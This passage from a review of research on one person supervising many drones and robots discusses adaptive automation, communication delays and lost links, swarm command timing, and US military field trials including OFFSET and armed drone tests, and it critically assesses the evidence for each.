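In adaptive automation, software changes how much it does according to the situation or the operator's condition. It might take over a task when a threat appears, when performance drops or when body sensors indicate overload. This is meant to help operators when they need it and keep them involved the rest of the time.

Parasuraman and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with 16 new participants and the same two vehicles. In one condition, participants had no help. In another, software that identified the drone's targets switched on halfway through every mission. In a third, adaptive condition, it switched on halfway only if the participant had noticed fewer than two of the first four icon jumps.

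| Result | No aid | Fixed aid | Adaptive aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon jumps noticed after the halfway point | 23% | 43% | 58% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly after the halfway point | 30% | 58% | 66% |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 43 | 33 | 24 |

Participants noticed more icon jumps and had a lower workload with adaptive automation than with fixed automation, but the difference in their answers was not statistically significant. The paper reports the improvement in noticing jumps as 54% in one place and 34% in another, and the averages give roughly 34%.

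Adaptation probably did not cause this improvement. Performance was so poor that the aid switched on in about 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, at the same point as in the fixed condition. The results were the same when the researchers excluded participants who had not received the aid, so withholding help from those who didn't need it cannot explain the advantage, and it is unclear what does. The experiment is much better evidence that taking over one of the operator's tasks frees attention for the others.

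In *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) suspected that any change in the level of automation might make operators pay more attention, whatever triggered it. In their simulation with several aircraft, the level changed according to performance for one group and elapsed time for the other. The groups' performance did not differ significantly, although the level changed significantly more often in the performance-based group. They recommended a follow-up in which each person in one group gets the same changes, at the same times, as a partner whose performance triggered them. This would separate the effect of good timing from the effect of change itself.

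Adaptive automation could also cause new problems, such as surprising the operator. An operator who doesn't notice a switch may neglect a task that has just returned to manual control, or repeat work the software is already doing. The 2009 experiment largely avoided this by announcing the aid through a speaker and on the screen. But announcements also interrupt the operator, and a busy operator may miss them.

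Another problem is oscillation, where the automation keeps switching on and off. Participants in the 2009 experiment noticed 58% of the jumps with the adaptive aid and 23% without any aid, and the threshold was 50%. If the software had applied its rule continuously, the aid would have raised performance above the threshold and switched off, then switched on again when performance fell. The researchers avoided this by leaving the aid on until the mission ended. Designers could instead set a higher threshold for switching off than for switching on, but if the higher one were 70%, the average participant might never lose the aid.

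The software's assessment of the operator can also be wrong, because it is based on only four icon jumps. Someone who notices 60% of jumps in the long run would still notice fewer than two out of four about 18% of the time, and get help they didn't need. Someone who notices only 30% would notice at least two about 35% of the time, and get no help. Waiting for more jumps would make the measurement more accurate but delay the help. In a real mission, the software would also have no record of which changes the operator had noticed unless the operator reported them, and body sensors can be wrong too.

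Switching in response to mission events, such as an approaching missile, does not require assessing the operator. But Parasuraman and colleagues point out that designers have to anticipate the right events, and that this method does not account for how well the operator is coping.

### Alerts through touch

Adding another flashing symbol to a crowded display may obscure as much information as it provides. Signals to other senses should interfere less with a visual task, and spoken alarms helped pilots monitor a second aircraft in the experiment by Wickens, Dixon and Chang. Wang and colleagues tested touch signals with 18 students and research staff, who monitored one simulated ground vehicle or drone at a time.

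Participants wore a vest with 40 small vibrating motors. After the vehicle had travelled by itself for about ten seconds, a sound signalled a hazard and up to three drones converged on it. The position of the vibration on the vest showed each drone's direction, with separate vibrations on the chest or abdomen for drones above or below. Participants used the screens alone, the vest with the screens off, or both.

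For the drone, average awareness scores were 16.0 with screens alone and 21.5 with either the vest alone or both. For the ground vehicle, they were 21.3 with screens alone, 23.7 with the vest alone and 25.5 with both. Workload ratings did not differ significantly between the three displays. But the test had only a 39% chance of detecting a difference of the size observed, so the vest might still increase workload slightly.

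The awareness scores are hard to interpret because of how they combine these self-ratings. Participants rated how well they understood the situation, how much attention they could supply and how much attention the situation demanded, and the researchers subtracted demand from the sum of the other two. With the screens off, people had less to look at and rated the demand lower. For the drone, these lower demand ratings account for about 59% of the vest's advantage over the screens. Compared with the screens alone, the vest and screens together significantly improved ratings of understanding, but the vest alone did not.

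Participants also reported the number, positions and order of the approaching vehicles after each trial, but Wang and colleagues do not analyse whether these reports were correct, so it is unclear whether participants missed fewer hazards with the vest. Since a sound announced every hazard, the study also did not test whether touch would rouse an operator whose attention had drifted.

A fleet would make the signals harder to design. In early tests, vibrations that swept across the body worked for a single hazard but confused people when there were several, so the researchers switched to simple vibrations at single points. With ten drones, the vest would have to indicate which drone was in danger as well as where the danger was coming from.

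## Delayed and lost communications

A display can show only what the communication link delivers. Signals between an operator and a distant vehicle may arrive late, at irregular intervals or not at all, and in a large fleet, different vehicles may have each of these problems at the same time.

### Why delay spoils manual control

Suppose someone is driving a robot through a delayed camera feed, and the robot drifts left. The driver steers right, but the picture still shows the drift, so they steer further right. When the picture catches up, the robot is already heading too far right, and the driver overcorrects to the left.

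A simple model shows when this becomes serious. Let e be the robot's distance from its intended line, and suppose the driver corrects in proportion to the error they see, which is τ seconds old:

de/dt = −k × e(t − τ),

where k is how strongly the driver reacts. If k × τ is below about 0.37, the robot returns smoothly to the line. Between 0.37 and 1.57 it weaves across the line before settling, and above 1.57 each swing is wider than the last. For a driver with k = 1 per second, weaving starts at a delay of 0.37 seconds and gets out of control at 1.57 seconds. These totals include the driver's own reaction time, so the link can use only part of them. A driver who reacts half as strongly can tolerate twice the delay, but the robot then takes longer to return to its line and usually has to go slower.

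Chen, Haas and colleagues (2006), in *Human-Robot Interface*, a review for the US Army, collected experiments on how much delay people can tolerate.

| Delay | Effect |
|---|---|
| 0.17 seconds | Drivers in a simulator had significantly worse control of their vehicle |
| 0.225 seconds | Pointing at a target took 64% longer than with almost no delay, and errors more than tripled |
| 0.3 seconds | Operators no longer coupled their commands to the robot's response |
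| 0.5 seconds | Inserting and extracting objects took significantly longer |
| About 1 second | Operators began to move and wait instead of steering continuously |

The delay operators can tolerate depends on the task. In the experiment where a half-second delay slowed insertion, people followed a moving target in three dimensions without any decline until the delay passed one second. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study related to remote surgery, put the threshold for tracing a path at 1.5 to 2 seconds. Experienced operators did substantially better than novices, so a limit measured with students may be too strict for trained crews.

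### Moving, waiting and checking

Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, timed a simple task with a remote manipulator. Under certain circumstances, they could use measurements made without a delay to predict how long the task would take with one. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, reported that most operators spontaneously adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy, in which they made a short movement without feedback, stopped until they could see the result, and then made the next one.

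This explains why a short delay can add a lot of time. Roughly,

time with delay = time without delay + number of waits × round-trip delay.

If a task takes 20 seconds without delay and requires eight separate movements, a three-second delay raises the total to 20 + 8 × 3 = 44 seconds. Doing it in four longer movements would take only 32 seconds, but longer movements without feedback risk larger errors.

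Moving and waiting works only if the vehicle can pause and its surroundings allow the delay. In the path-tracing study, when participants could not set their own pace, accuracy kept getting worse as delays grew beyond 1.5 seconds, and some people could not finish in the 90 seconds allowed. A ground robot can usually stop while its operator waits for a picture, but a fixed-wing drone has to keep flying.

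### How long signals take

The distance a signal travels sets a minimum delay. The figures below cover only the round trip between operator and vehicle at example distances.

| Link | Minimum round trip |
|---|---|
| Radio to a drone 10 km away | Less than 0.0001 seconds |
| Satellite 550 km overhead | 0.007 seconds |
| Geostationary satellite, about 36,000 km up | 0.48 seconds |
| Sound signals to an underwater vehicle 3 km away | 4 seconds |

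Cameras, video compression, relays and screens add to these times. A local radio link may therefore take a tenth of a second or more, which is close to the delay at which driving gets worse. A geostationary link exceeds most of the thresholds for manual control even without the added equipment delay.

Bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry per second, is a separate limit that matters more as the fleet grows. Chen and colleagues' 2006 review cites a recommendation of at least eight video frames per second for driving a ground robot, and an experiment in which remote manipulation became almost impossible below three. A shared link that carries 40 frames per second can give five vehicles the recommended eight, or 20 vehicles two each. An operator who only needs to check on the vehicles might manage with two frames per second, but would have to take bandwidth from the others to drive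 one.

### Supervisory control and the old picture

Under supervisory control, the vehicle uses its own sensors to correct its course without waiting for the link. If a drone has five minutes to fly to its next point, a half-second delay in the order hardly matters. O'Brien (1996), in *Task-level Control for Networked Telerobotics*, describes a method for controlling robots when delays exceed 40 times the robot's dominant time constant, a measure of how quickly it responds. For a robot with a time constant of a tenth of a second, that would mean delays of over four seconds.

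But the operator still makes decisions from old information. The distance a vehicle covers between its last report and the arrival of a command is

distance = speed × (age of the report on screen + time to decide + time for the command to arrive).

Suppose a drone flies at 25 metres per second and reports its position every ten seconds. Messages take one second each way, and the operator needs eight seconds to decide and send a command.

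1. If the operator reads the position as soon as it arrives, it is one second old. The command reaches the drone 1 + 8 + 1 = 10 seconds after the report, and the drone has flown 250 metres.
2. If the operator reads it just before the next report arrives, it is 11 seconds old. The total is 20 seconds, or 500 metres, unless the operator notices the new report and reconsiders.

Eliminating the link delay would reduce the longer distance only to 450 metres, while reporting every second would reduce it to 275 metres, so more frequent reports could be more useful than a better radio. The vehicle also travels further during wait time, when the operator is busy or hasn't noticed the problem, although the display can update in the meantime.

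The effect of a delay also depends on the type of command. A drone told to "turn left now" turns hundreds of metres past the point the operator intended, while "fly to the bridge" works from wherever the drone is. An order to follow a truck falls between the two, because a truck travelling at 15 metres per second could be 300 metres from its reported position after 20 seconds.

Luck and others (2006) tested the effects of delay at different levels of automation with a simulated search-and-rescue ground robot. Coovert, Prewett and colleagues (2010) report in *Development of Principles for Multimodal Displays in Army Human-Robot Operations* that longer delays caused more errors and slower work. More automation reduced both errors and completion time, and it lessened the harm from delay. This supports the case for supervisory control, but Coovert and colleagues give only the direction of the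 effects, so it is unclear how much of the harm automation removed. Participants also controlled only one robot, so the experiment doesn't show how delay affects someone supervising many.

Luck and others also found that people worked faster when the delay was fixed than when it varied. A driver can learn to allow for a steady half-second delay, and Chen and colleagues note in their 2006 review that operators often oversteer or repeat commands when they cannot predict the delay. However, Coovert and colleagues list a 2003 navigation experiment in which people made more errors and worked more slowly when the delay was constant than when it varied. They also list a 2008 experiment with simulated air and ground vehicles in which a quarter-second delay did not significantly affect performance but made the system less usable.

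### Swarms that are still settling

Delay has a less obvious effect on swarms, because sending a new command too soon can do harm. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, studied this with 21 people who each guided 40 simulated robots around a 100-metre-wide square. The robots had to find 40 coloured targets, each of which counted only if at least six robots detected it at once.

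When the operator ordered a new heading, each robot misread it by a random amount. Every two seconds, the robots then averaged their headings with those of their neighbours. Suppose four robots are ordered north, with errors of 30 and 10 degrees to the left and 15 and 25 degrees to the right. These errors average zero, so if all four robots can sense one another, one round of averaging points them all north. In a large swarm, where each robot senses only its neighbours, the robots need several rounds to agree. A new heading sent before then introduces fresh errors, and the swarm may start to break up.

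Walker and colleagues call the benefit of leaving a swarm alone for a while "neglect benevolence". The swarm may first improve without attention and only later need a new order. Under the usual idea of neglect time, a vehicle's performance falls the longer the operator ignores it.

Participants worked without delay, with a delay of ten seconds each way, and with the same delay plus a predictive display. The display used each robot's current speed and heading to predict where it would be when the next command could take effect.

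| Average result | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| Commands given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

Delay significantly reduced the number of targets found, but the swarm stayed better connected, apparently because operators waited longer between heading commands. This is reasonable evidence for neglect benevolence, though the better connectivity did not make up for the drop in targets found. The robots moved at half a metre per second, so they travelled ten metres in the 20 seconds before an operator could see the effect of an order.

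The number of targets found with the predictive display did not differ significantly from the number found without delay. Walker and colleagues conclude that the display removed the harm caused by delay, but a study of 21 people may be too small to detect a remaining loss of one target. They also do not report directly comparing the display with the plain delayed view. Prediction should be easier for robots that move at a constant speed than for vehicles that change their own plans.

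Operators could also order the robots to space themselves out and stay together, and despite the delay they usually did so before they could have seen the effect of their last heading. Those who frequently gave this order kept the swarm better connected, but its direction was less accurate. Those who seldom gave it allowed more headings to settle but covered less ground. The groups found similar numbers of targets, so the best time to intervene depends on what the swarm is supposed to do.

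In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) proved that the effect exists for a class of linear systems and developed an algorithm to calculate the best time for a command. They argued that people have limited ability to judge this time unaided. But in an experiment reported in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) found that people could learn to get close to the best timing, and that displays showing how far the swarm had agreed could help. A command interface might therefore warn that a swarm is still settling, but let the operator override the warning in an emergency.

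### Losing the link

If the link fails completely, a vehicle has to follow instructions it already has. It might continue its task, circle, climb to regain the signal, return home or land. The best choice can change during a mission. For example, returning home becomes dangerous if a threat has appeared on the route since take-off. Instructions also have to be coordinated across a fleet, because drones that lose contact at once and head home at the same height could collide.

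Pre-set behaviour also helps the operator locate a vehicle that has lost contact. After five minutes without contact, a drone flying at 25 metres per second could be anywhere within 7.5 km of its last known position, an area of about 177 square kilometres. If the operator knows that the drone will return along a fixed route, they need to search only that route.

Under management by consent, a drone that loses its link cannot attack, because it needs the operator's approval. Under management by exception, a drone might attack after 30 seconds unless the operator objects, so the attack may go ahead because a lost link blocked the objection. Delay also shortens the time for a veto when the link is working. If messages take ten seconds each way, the operator has only ten of the 30 seconds to decide. Designers can keep a drone from attacking when the link is down by making it check the link first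 and cancel the attack if it gets no reply.

Operators face a burst of work when vehicles reconnect. Suppose 12 vehicles return after jamming and each takes 20 seconds to check, for a total of four minutes. If other duties take up 60% of the operator's time, 40% is left for the checks, so they take 4/0.4 = 10 minutes. If other duties take up 80%, the checks take 20 minutes, and an operator whose link fails every 15 minutes never catches up. Software could put vehicles with urgent problems first and summarise what each one did while out of contact.

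Vehicles that reconnect may also appear on the display all at once. Sudden large increases made people less accurate in the swarm experiments by Hunt and colleagues, so it could help to return vehicles to the display in small groups, as long as urgent ones don't have to wait.

### Reports of different ages

Some links stay up but let vehicles report only in turn. If ten drones each report once a minute, one every six seconds, the positions on the map range from new to almost a minute old. The map may therefore show the fleet in an arrangement it was never in.

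Suppose two drones follow the same route at 25 metres per second, with the second 500 metres behind the first. If the first drone's position report is 30 seconds old and the second's is new, the map shows the first drone 750 metres behind its true position, and so 250 metres behind the second. An operator who wants the leading drone to inspect something ahead would choose the second drone by mistake.

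A display could show the age of each report, or estimate every drone's current position. Estimates make the map easier to read, but they can hide that a drone has turned or crashed since its last report. A symbol that fades or spreads out as its information ages would show this uncertainty, but it would also add clutter.

Most recent experiments on delay have one person driving one vehicle, and there is little evidence from 2025 or 2026 on people supervising several vehicles while communication links fail and return. Simulations can show whether a fleet finishes its mission under those conditions, but not how long an operator needs to understand what happened. An experiment could have operators supervise the same fleet with steady, staggered and interrupted reports from the vehicles, then compare what they say about the vehicles' positions and tasks with the true ones.

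### Flying on is different from staying under supervision

More onboard autonomy is a good solution to part of the problem. A vehicle that can avoid obstacles, change its route and manage its fuel can survive a broken link. Without these abilities, any interruption could end the mission or result in the loss of the vehicle. DARPA has tested groups of vehicles with communications offline.

A vehicle may keep flying while the link is down, but the operator cannot see what it is doing, stop it or send it a new goal. A commander can assign new tasks only to units still in contact. Autonomy can also make reconnection harder, because the operator has to understand any choices the vehicle made autonomously. An operator has more to catch up on when a drone has searched three areas and chosen a new target than when it has circled for ten minutes.

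Grosvenor and colleagues' GURU system combines human approval and override with a rules engine that can veto actions. If the rules engine ran on the vehicle, its veto could still work without a link, but the human checks could not. For example, the rules could stop a drone from entering forbidden airspace, but if friendly troops had moved into an area where attacks were allowed an hour ago, the rules would not reflect the change.

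Designers could give each order an expiry time or a geographical limit. For example, a drone might continue searching for 20 minutes without contact but have no authority to attack. Such limits keep the drone's actions closer to what the operator last approved, but they also let an enemy stop attacks by jamming the link. Longer or broader authority makes jamming less effective but increases the chance that the drone acts on an outdated order. Better onboard software can reduce some errors, but someone must still decide how long an order stays valid without contact.

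Manual control also remains the fallback for many problems that software cannot solve. Chen, Haas and Barnes (2007), in *Human Performance Issues and User Interface Design for Teleoperated Robots*, expected it to be an important default mode even for autonomous systems. If a drone reconnects over a slow satellite link and needs someone to fly it manually, the delay thresholds for manual control apply again, and the operator has to fly that drone while catching up on the rest of the fleet.

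## Field trials in United States military programmes

In a field trial, radio failures, flat batteries and bad weather can happen at once, and nobody can pause the vehicles while the operator catches up. The trial with the most detailed human data took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, an army base in Kentucky and Tennessee. It was the last of six exercises in OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a DARPA programme that began in 2017 (DARPA, *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment*, 2021). The programme aimed for infantry units to use swarms of more than 250 drones in cities (Steinquest, *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program*, 2021).

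### The mock town and its targets

Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman each led a team that brought a swarm. Adams and colleagues worked on the Raytheon team and studied its two swarm commanders, whose workload ratings did not always match their sensor readings. The team used small commercial aircraft and ground robots that cost about $750 to $3,900 each. They operated in an army training town with power lines, kerbs, bridges between buildings and other obstacles.

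DARPA placed printed markers around the town to represent civilians, enemy fighters, bombs and pieces of intelligence. When a vehicle's camera read a marker, software looked up what it stood for. Some markers could interact with vehicles over Bluetooth. A "hostile" could knock out a vehicle that came too close, and some targets had to be approached by several vehicles at once. Knocked-out ground robots drove to a "medic" if the swarm had found one, and knocked-out aircraft flew back to the launch area. A mission usually involved gathering intelligence, then finding and securing a high-value target.

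The markers made identification much easier than it would be in combat, because software can read a printed code far more reliably than it can recognise a missile launcher under a net. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that less reliable sensors might increase the commander's workload. The programme had tried live video in earlier exercises, but the pictures were poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles often lost contact. The exercise therefore tested how well one person could assign tasks to a swarm, but provided little evidence of how well that person could interpret what its sensors detected.

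### Giving orders in virtual reality

The commander worked on the second floor of a concrete-block building, out of sight of the vehicles. A virtual reality headset showed a three-dimensional model of the town, which the commander could turn, move and resize with hand controllers. Pointing at a vehicle brought up its type, equipment, battery level, connection and current task. A synthetic voice announced failed orders.

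A mission ran roughly as follows:

1. Beforehand, the team wrote a plan and refined it in a simulator. The plan consisted of "tactics", which are plays such as searching the outside of a building.
2. The commander loaded the plan and triggered its stages. There was often one stage for each part of the town, to reduce the risk of collisions between aircraft.
3. A program called the dispatcher chose vehicles that were nearby and had the right equipment, unless the commander named particular ones.
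4. Each vehicle planned its own route. If another vehicle blocked its way, it tried to solve the problem itself before the commander stepped in.
5. When an aircraft's battery ran low, another could take over its task automatically. Batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, and people in the launch area replaced them by hand.
6. The commander responded to new intelligence by issuing more tactics, because the interface offered no real way to change the plan during a mission.

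This arrangement required far fewer orders than there were vehicles. On 16 November, the plan used eight tactics to launch the swarm, and the commander later issued a single tactic meant for almost 60 vehicles. One commander said that running a plan was a fairly low workload but caused a lot of anxiety at launch, because one wrong step could have serious consequences.

Both commanders said that selecting individual vehicles, rather than leaving the choice to the dispatcher, added to their workload. In one of the first shifts that mixed real and simulated vehicles, the team discovered that the dispatcher would assign either kind to a task. An unexpected take-off could endanger the safety crew, so the commander was told to launch only simulated aircraft and had to pick them out one by one. This commander reported feeling "red lined" when orders like these kept coming.

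### How many robots one commander had

The strongest evidence for one person supervising 100 robots is the shift on 16 November, when DARPA had invited distinguished visitors. The largest fleet flew two days later, but both commanders were in charge of it.

| | 16 November | 18 November, afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm commanders | 1 | 2 |
| Real vehicles available | 81 aircraft, 10 ground robots | 110 aircraft, 30 ground robots |
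| Simulated vehicles added later | 30 | 50 |
| Different vehicles deployed | 103 | 110 |
| Commanders whose workload was measured | 1 | 1 |

The figure of 103 includes simulated vehicles and counts every vehicle that took part at any point in a two-hour shift. In the first 35 minutes, before the simulated vehicles joined, the commander deployed 74 different real vehicles, many more than once. The number active at any moment was lower, because targets quickly disabled many vehicles and aircraft had to return for batteries. For example, if 80 aircraft each flew for 15 minutes in every hour, an average of 20 would be in the air.

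The C4ISRNET article *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* gave a larger number, reporting that a single operator had controlled 130 physical and 30 simulated drones with Raytheon's system. Adams and colleagues list 14 shifts, none with those numbers. The nearest match in total size is the afternoon with two commanders. However, the team completed 20 shifts, so the article may refer to one that the paper leaves out.

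### What the overload figure means

The algorithm produced 12,181 usable workload estimates over 12 shifts. Adams and colleagues report that 3.2% of them fell in the overload range, but the 377 overload estimates they count are 3.1% of the total. They seem to have divided by the 11,804 normal estimates instead of all of them, though the difference is trivial. With one estimate every five seconds, 377 estimates amount to about 31 minutes of overload in 17 hours. The percentage doesn't show when the overload happened. Eight of the 12 shifts had some, so Adams and colleagues can also reasonably say in their abstract that workload crossed the threshold "frequently".

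Overload did not follow the size of the fleet closely. The table shows some of the shifts, with percentages calculated from the paper's counts.

| Shift | Vehicles planned or available | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 15:00, indoors | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 16 November, first 35 minutes | 91 real | 16.2% |
| 16 November, remainder | 91 real, 30 simulated | 4.7% |
| 17 November, 14:00 | 31 real | 0% |
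| 18 November, 10:00 | 27 real | 2.3% |
| 18 November, 13:30, two commanders | 140 real, 50 simulated | 0% for the one measured |

On 11 November, when rain forced the team into a hotel conference room, one commander was overloaded for nearly a tenth of an hour-long shift with only 26 simulated vehicles. This result doesn't show that fleet size is unimportant, because the missions, commanders and software problems also changed from shift to shift. Across all shifts, one commander was in overload for 4.8% of estimates and the other for 1.7%. A controlled experiment would have given the same commander the same mission with different numbers of vehicles.

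On 16 November, the first overload spikes came when vehicles got in each other's way after the mass launch. The commander normally let the vehicles resolve these conflicts on their own, but intervened early because visitors were watching. The estimate peaked at 10:07, while the commander was working out which aircraft were still blocked and whether those coming back had finished their tasks or been knocked out. The longest overload of the shift lasted three and a half minutes and came later, when the commander was again trying to establish which vehicles were still active and which needed batteries. Group orders had made it quick to launch the swarm, but checking the status of its vehicles was still slow.

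The longest overload of the exercise lasted just over four minutes and happened on 17 November, when almost no vehicles were flying. The radio network had failed repeatedly, and the team had restarted the system with 30 simulated vehicles. The commander was creating orders that the system did not carry out properly. Faulty software can therefore overload an operator even when the fleet is small.

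### Gaps in the workload data

The sensors had never been used outside a laboratory, and some of them failed. The noise meter stopped working during every shift. It recorded useful data in only five shifts, and for only 22% of the data points in those shifts. The researchers filled the gaps with random values drawn from a bell curve around the average, which affected the estimates of both auditory and cognitive workload. Several shifts had no speech data, so the researchers used average values from a model. They also used model averages for visual workload in every shift, so the scores do not reflect any strain from searching a crowded display.

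Fixed values in the overall workload score can hide idleness as well as strain. On the afternoon of 18 November, one commander had nothing to do while the team waited for the other commander to launch the plan. The idle commander's estimated cognitive workload dropped to about 12 out of 100, but the overall score stayed around 35, above the underload threshold of 25. None of the 12,181 estimates fell in the underload range, which may reflect the scoring more than the commanders' experience.

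Stress, however, seems to have inflated some scores. On the visitors' day, the commander rated their stress at the maximum about 15 minutes before the start, so some of the overload in those first 35 minutes may have been stage fright. Because there are errors in both directions, the true share of time in overload could be higher or lower than 3%, and the exact figure deserves little weight.

The commanders' own accounts support only the more modest conclusion that the work was usually manageable. One said that being overloaded never affected their performance, but that they would have struggled to stay standing for much longer than three hours. The other said it was too much to pick vehicles individually or to command with old information. In the second case, position reports were at least half a minute behind, and the commander said, "We were flying blind." A drone moving at 5 metres per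 second would cover 150 metres in half a minute, a long way in a small town.

### The people around the commander

Both commanders had helped to develop the system since 2017 and used its interface for three to eight hours in an average week. On 17 November, when the interface failed to display an order, the commander was able to fix the software during the shift. Later that day, in gusts of up to 28 miles per hour, some aircraft began to fall almost immediately after take-off. The commander was getting no position reports and could not order the others home until a change to the communication settings restored contact. About six minutes passed between launching the plan and starting to recall the aircraft, and an infantry soldier with a few weeks of training might have needed considerably longer.

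The commander also had a lot of help. Safety spotters watched the vehicles in the field, other staff changed batteries, and someone else ran the dispatcher in a separate area. Another person walked through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to revive aircraft that had been knocked out. The experimenter studying the commander also relayed messages between the commander and the rest of the team.

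One team member was responsible for choosing which plan and tactics to issue, and would tell the swarm commander, for example, to search a particular building. The "swarm commander" was therefore often closer to what is usually called an operator, who supervises vehicles, than to a commander, who also decides what the vehicles are used for. Both swarm commanders said that talking to teammates increased their workload, and one singled out a colleague who kept switching between asking for information and requesting new tasks.

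Another OFFSET team divided the work more formally. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes five roles the team developed over five field experiments: a swarm commander, a swarm operator, an engineer who looked after the swarm's health, a field operations officer and field support staff. The commander set objectives and revised the plan but did not directly command the swarm. The operator watched the situation, reported intelligence and recommended tactics. At least two people were supervising this swarm, so counting only operators would understate the number of supervisors.

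### What one person and 100 robots establishes

Adams and colleagues answer yes to the question in their paper's title, and the exercise supports that answer in a limited sense. One well-practised person could deploy about 100 cheap vehicles, some of them simulated, and keep giving them useful work over a two-hour shift. Software chose most of the vehicles, and a team handled everything physical. This is an achievement that a simulator study with students could not have shown, because the vehicles flew among buildings and in bad weather, the network was unreliable, and the commander had no direct view of the vehicles.

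It is much weaker evidence that one person could supervise 100 robots well. The paper reports that the commanders completed their missions, but doesn't score their performance, such as by the share of targets found or the number of failing vehicles the commander missed. It doesn't compare one commander with two on the same mission, or 100 vehicles with 50, so readers can't tell whether half as many robots would have achieved as much. Measurements from simpler experiments, such as how long a vehicle waited before the operator noticed a problem, would have been very useful.

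The shift with two commanders gives only weak evidence about the value of a second person. They divided the town into east and west, which kept most of their orders apart. One commander found that this lowered their workload, and the sensors recorded no overload for that person. The other launched the plan, had to keep explaining their actions near the boundary, and felt that their workload was higher. The researchers did not collect sensor data for this second commander, so the sensor result covers only the person with the easier role.

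The system was also designed for a commander close to the fighting with a fast, reliable connection, and vehicles needed a clear line of sight to the base station. Even so, the network caused some of the worst problems of the exercise. A more distant commander or an enemy jamming the signal would presumably make them worse.

### Fifty aircraft in 2015

Six years earlier, researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School in California had flown 50 autonomous aircraft at once. Hunsaker (2015), in *ARSENL Reaches Its Ultimate Goal of 50 Autonomous UAVs in Flight*, reports that the flight took place at Camp Roberts on 27 August and beat the group's previous record of 30, set five weeks earlier. The aircraft flew in two groups of 25, exchanged information over wireless links and followed leaders.

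Inside Unmanned Systems' *Naval Postgraduate School Fly 50 UAS at the Same Time* says that two operators managed the aircraft, and Elektor's *If you think one drone with rockets is scary…* (2015) gives one operator for each group. The ratio was therefore 25 aircraft per operator, half what the headline number might suggest. Unlike the Fort Campbell total, the figure of 50 counts real aircraft that were all in the air at the same time.

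The flight provides less evidence about the operators. They have few decisions to make when aircraft follow a leader, and these accounts don't measure what the operators noticed or how busy they were. The purpose was to show that the aircraft could launch, communicate and stay coordinated. The Naval Postgraduate School's later article *NPS ARSENL Advances Team vs Team Swarm Research* describes the goal as flying 50 aircraft "with limited human interaction". The flights still depended on many people on the ground, and the school's *Today at NPS August 2015* (2015) credits professors, naval reservists, summer interns and students with making them possible.

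### Losing contact on purpose

DARPA's CODE programme (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) tested whether aircraft could continue a mission when cut off from their supervisor. In trials in Arizona that DARPA announced in 2019, up to six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones received objectives from a human mission commander. The aircraft divided the work among themselves and continued when communications and GPS were unavailable.

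This is useful evidence about neglect time because it suggests that aircraft can keep working through a long loss of contact. The 30 aircraft don't belong on the list of fleets that one person has supervised, since nobody was supervising them while the link was down. To learn about the commander, a trial of this kind would have to measure how well the person catches up once contact returns.

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, so the person directing them may also be flying. A trial that scored only the pilot's flying or only the drones' mission could miss poor performance in the other. In the experiment by Wickens, Dixon and Chang, student pilots given a second aircraft maintained their performance on steering and main targets but found fewer hidden bunkers. Fighter pilots might protect their most important tasks in the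 same way, and evaluators would have to measure the less important ones to detect this.

### Three armed drones

By early 2026, the US military had tested one-to-many control with live warheads. The Polish news report *Trzy cele zwalczone jednocześnie po raz pierwszy w historii* (Chip.pl, 2026) describes a defense department video in which one soldier oversaw three small attack drones as they struck separate targets at the same time. According to the report, this was probably the first documented lethal attack of its kind. The test was part of a Pentagon initiative called Swarm Forge.

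The drones used software from Auterion. The test took place at a military range in Florida, according to Kiến Thức's Vietnamese report *Auterion thử nghiệm bầy đàn drone Skynode tấn công đa mục tiêu*. The operator designated the targets, and the software handled navigation, formation, collision avoidance and the final approach. The drones destroyed all three targets.

Three drones is a small number for one operator by the standards of this research, so the live warheads were a bigger advance than the ratio of drones to operators. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, told reporters that the test showed a historic level of trust in the system. The military was willing to arm drones that nobody was steering, but whether that trust was justified depends on how the system behaves when something goes wrong. One successful attack on a range provides little evidence of that.

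Chip.pl reports that each drone would continue its task even if it lost all contact with the operator. An operator who saw a civilian near a target after the link failed could therefore not stop the attack. A better test would include a target that becomes forbidden after launch, and would record how often operators notice the change in time and whether their order to abort reaches the drone.

Such demonstrations are also becoming more complicated. In November 2026, the US Army combined coordinated drone strikes with uncrewed ground vehicles and existing missile systems in a live-fire demonstration in Germany. Singsit (2026) reports in *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* that the army was evaluating options for future formations. An operator in such a mixed force might have to keep track of other people's weapons as well as their own drones.

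### The orchestrator competition

The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator contest, which began on 13 January 2026, could produce much better evidence. DIU runs it with the US Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office in the defense department. Entrants must build software that lets one operator direct vehicles from different manufacturers that were never designed to work together. Commanders would be able to express their intent by voice, text or touch (Jamison, 2026, *DIU, DAWG & Navy Launch $100M Prize Challenge for Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator*).

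The contest has some advantages over earlier trials. Companies test their software alongside military operators in the field, so the results should depend less on the skill of the people who wrote it. The rounds become more complex, which could reveal where each system starts to fail. Operator workload is also one of the judging criteria.

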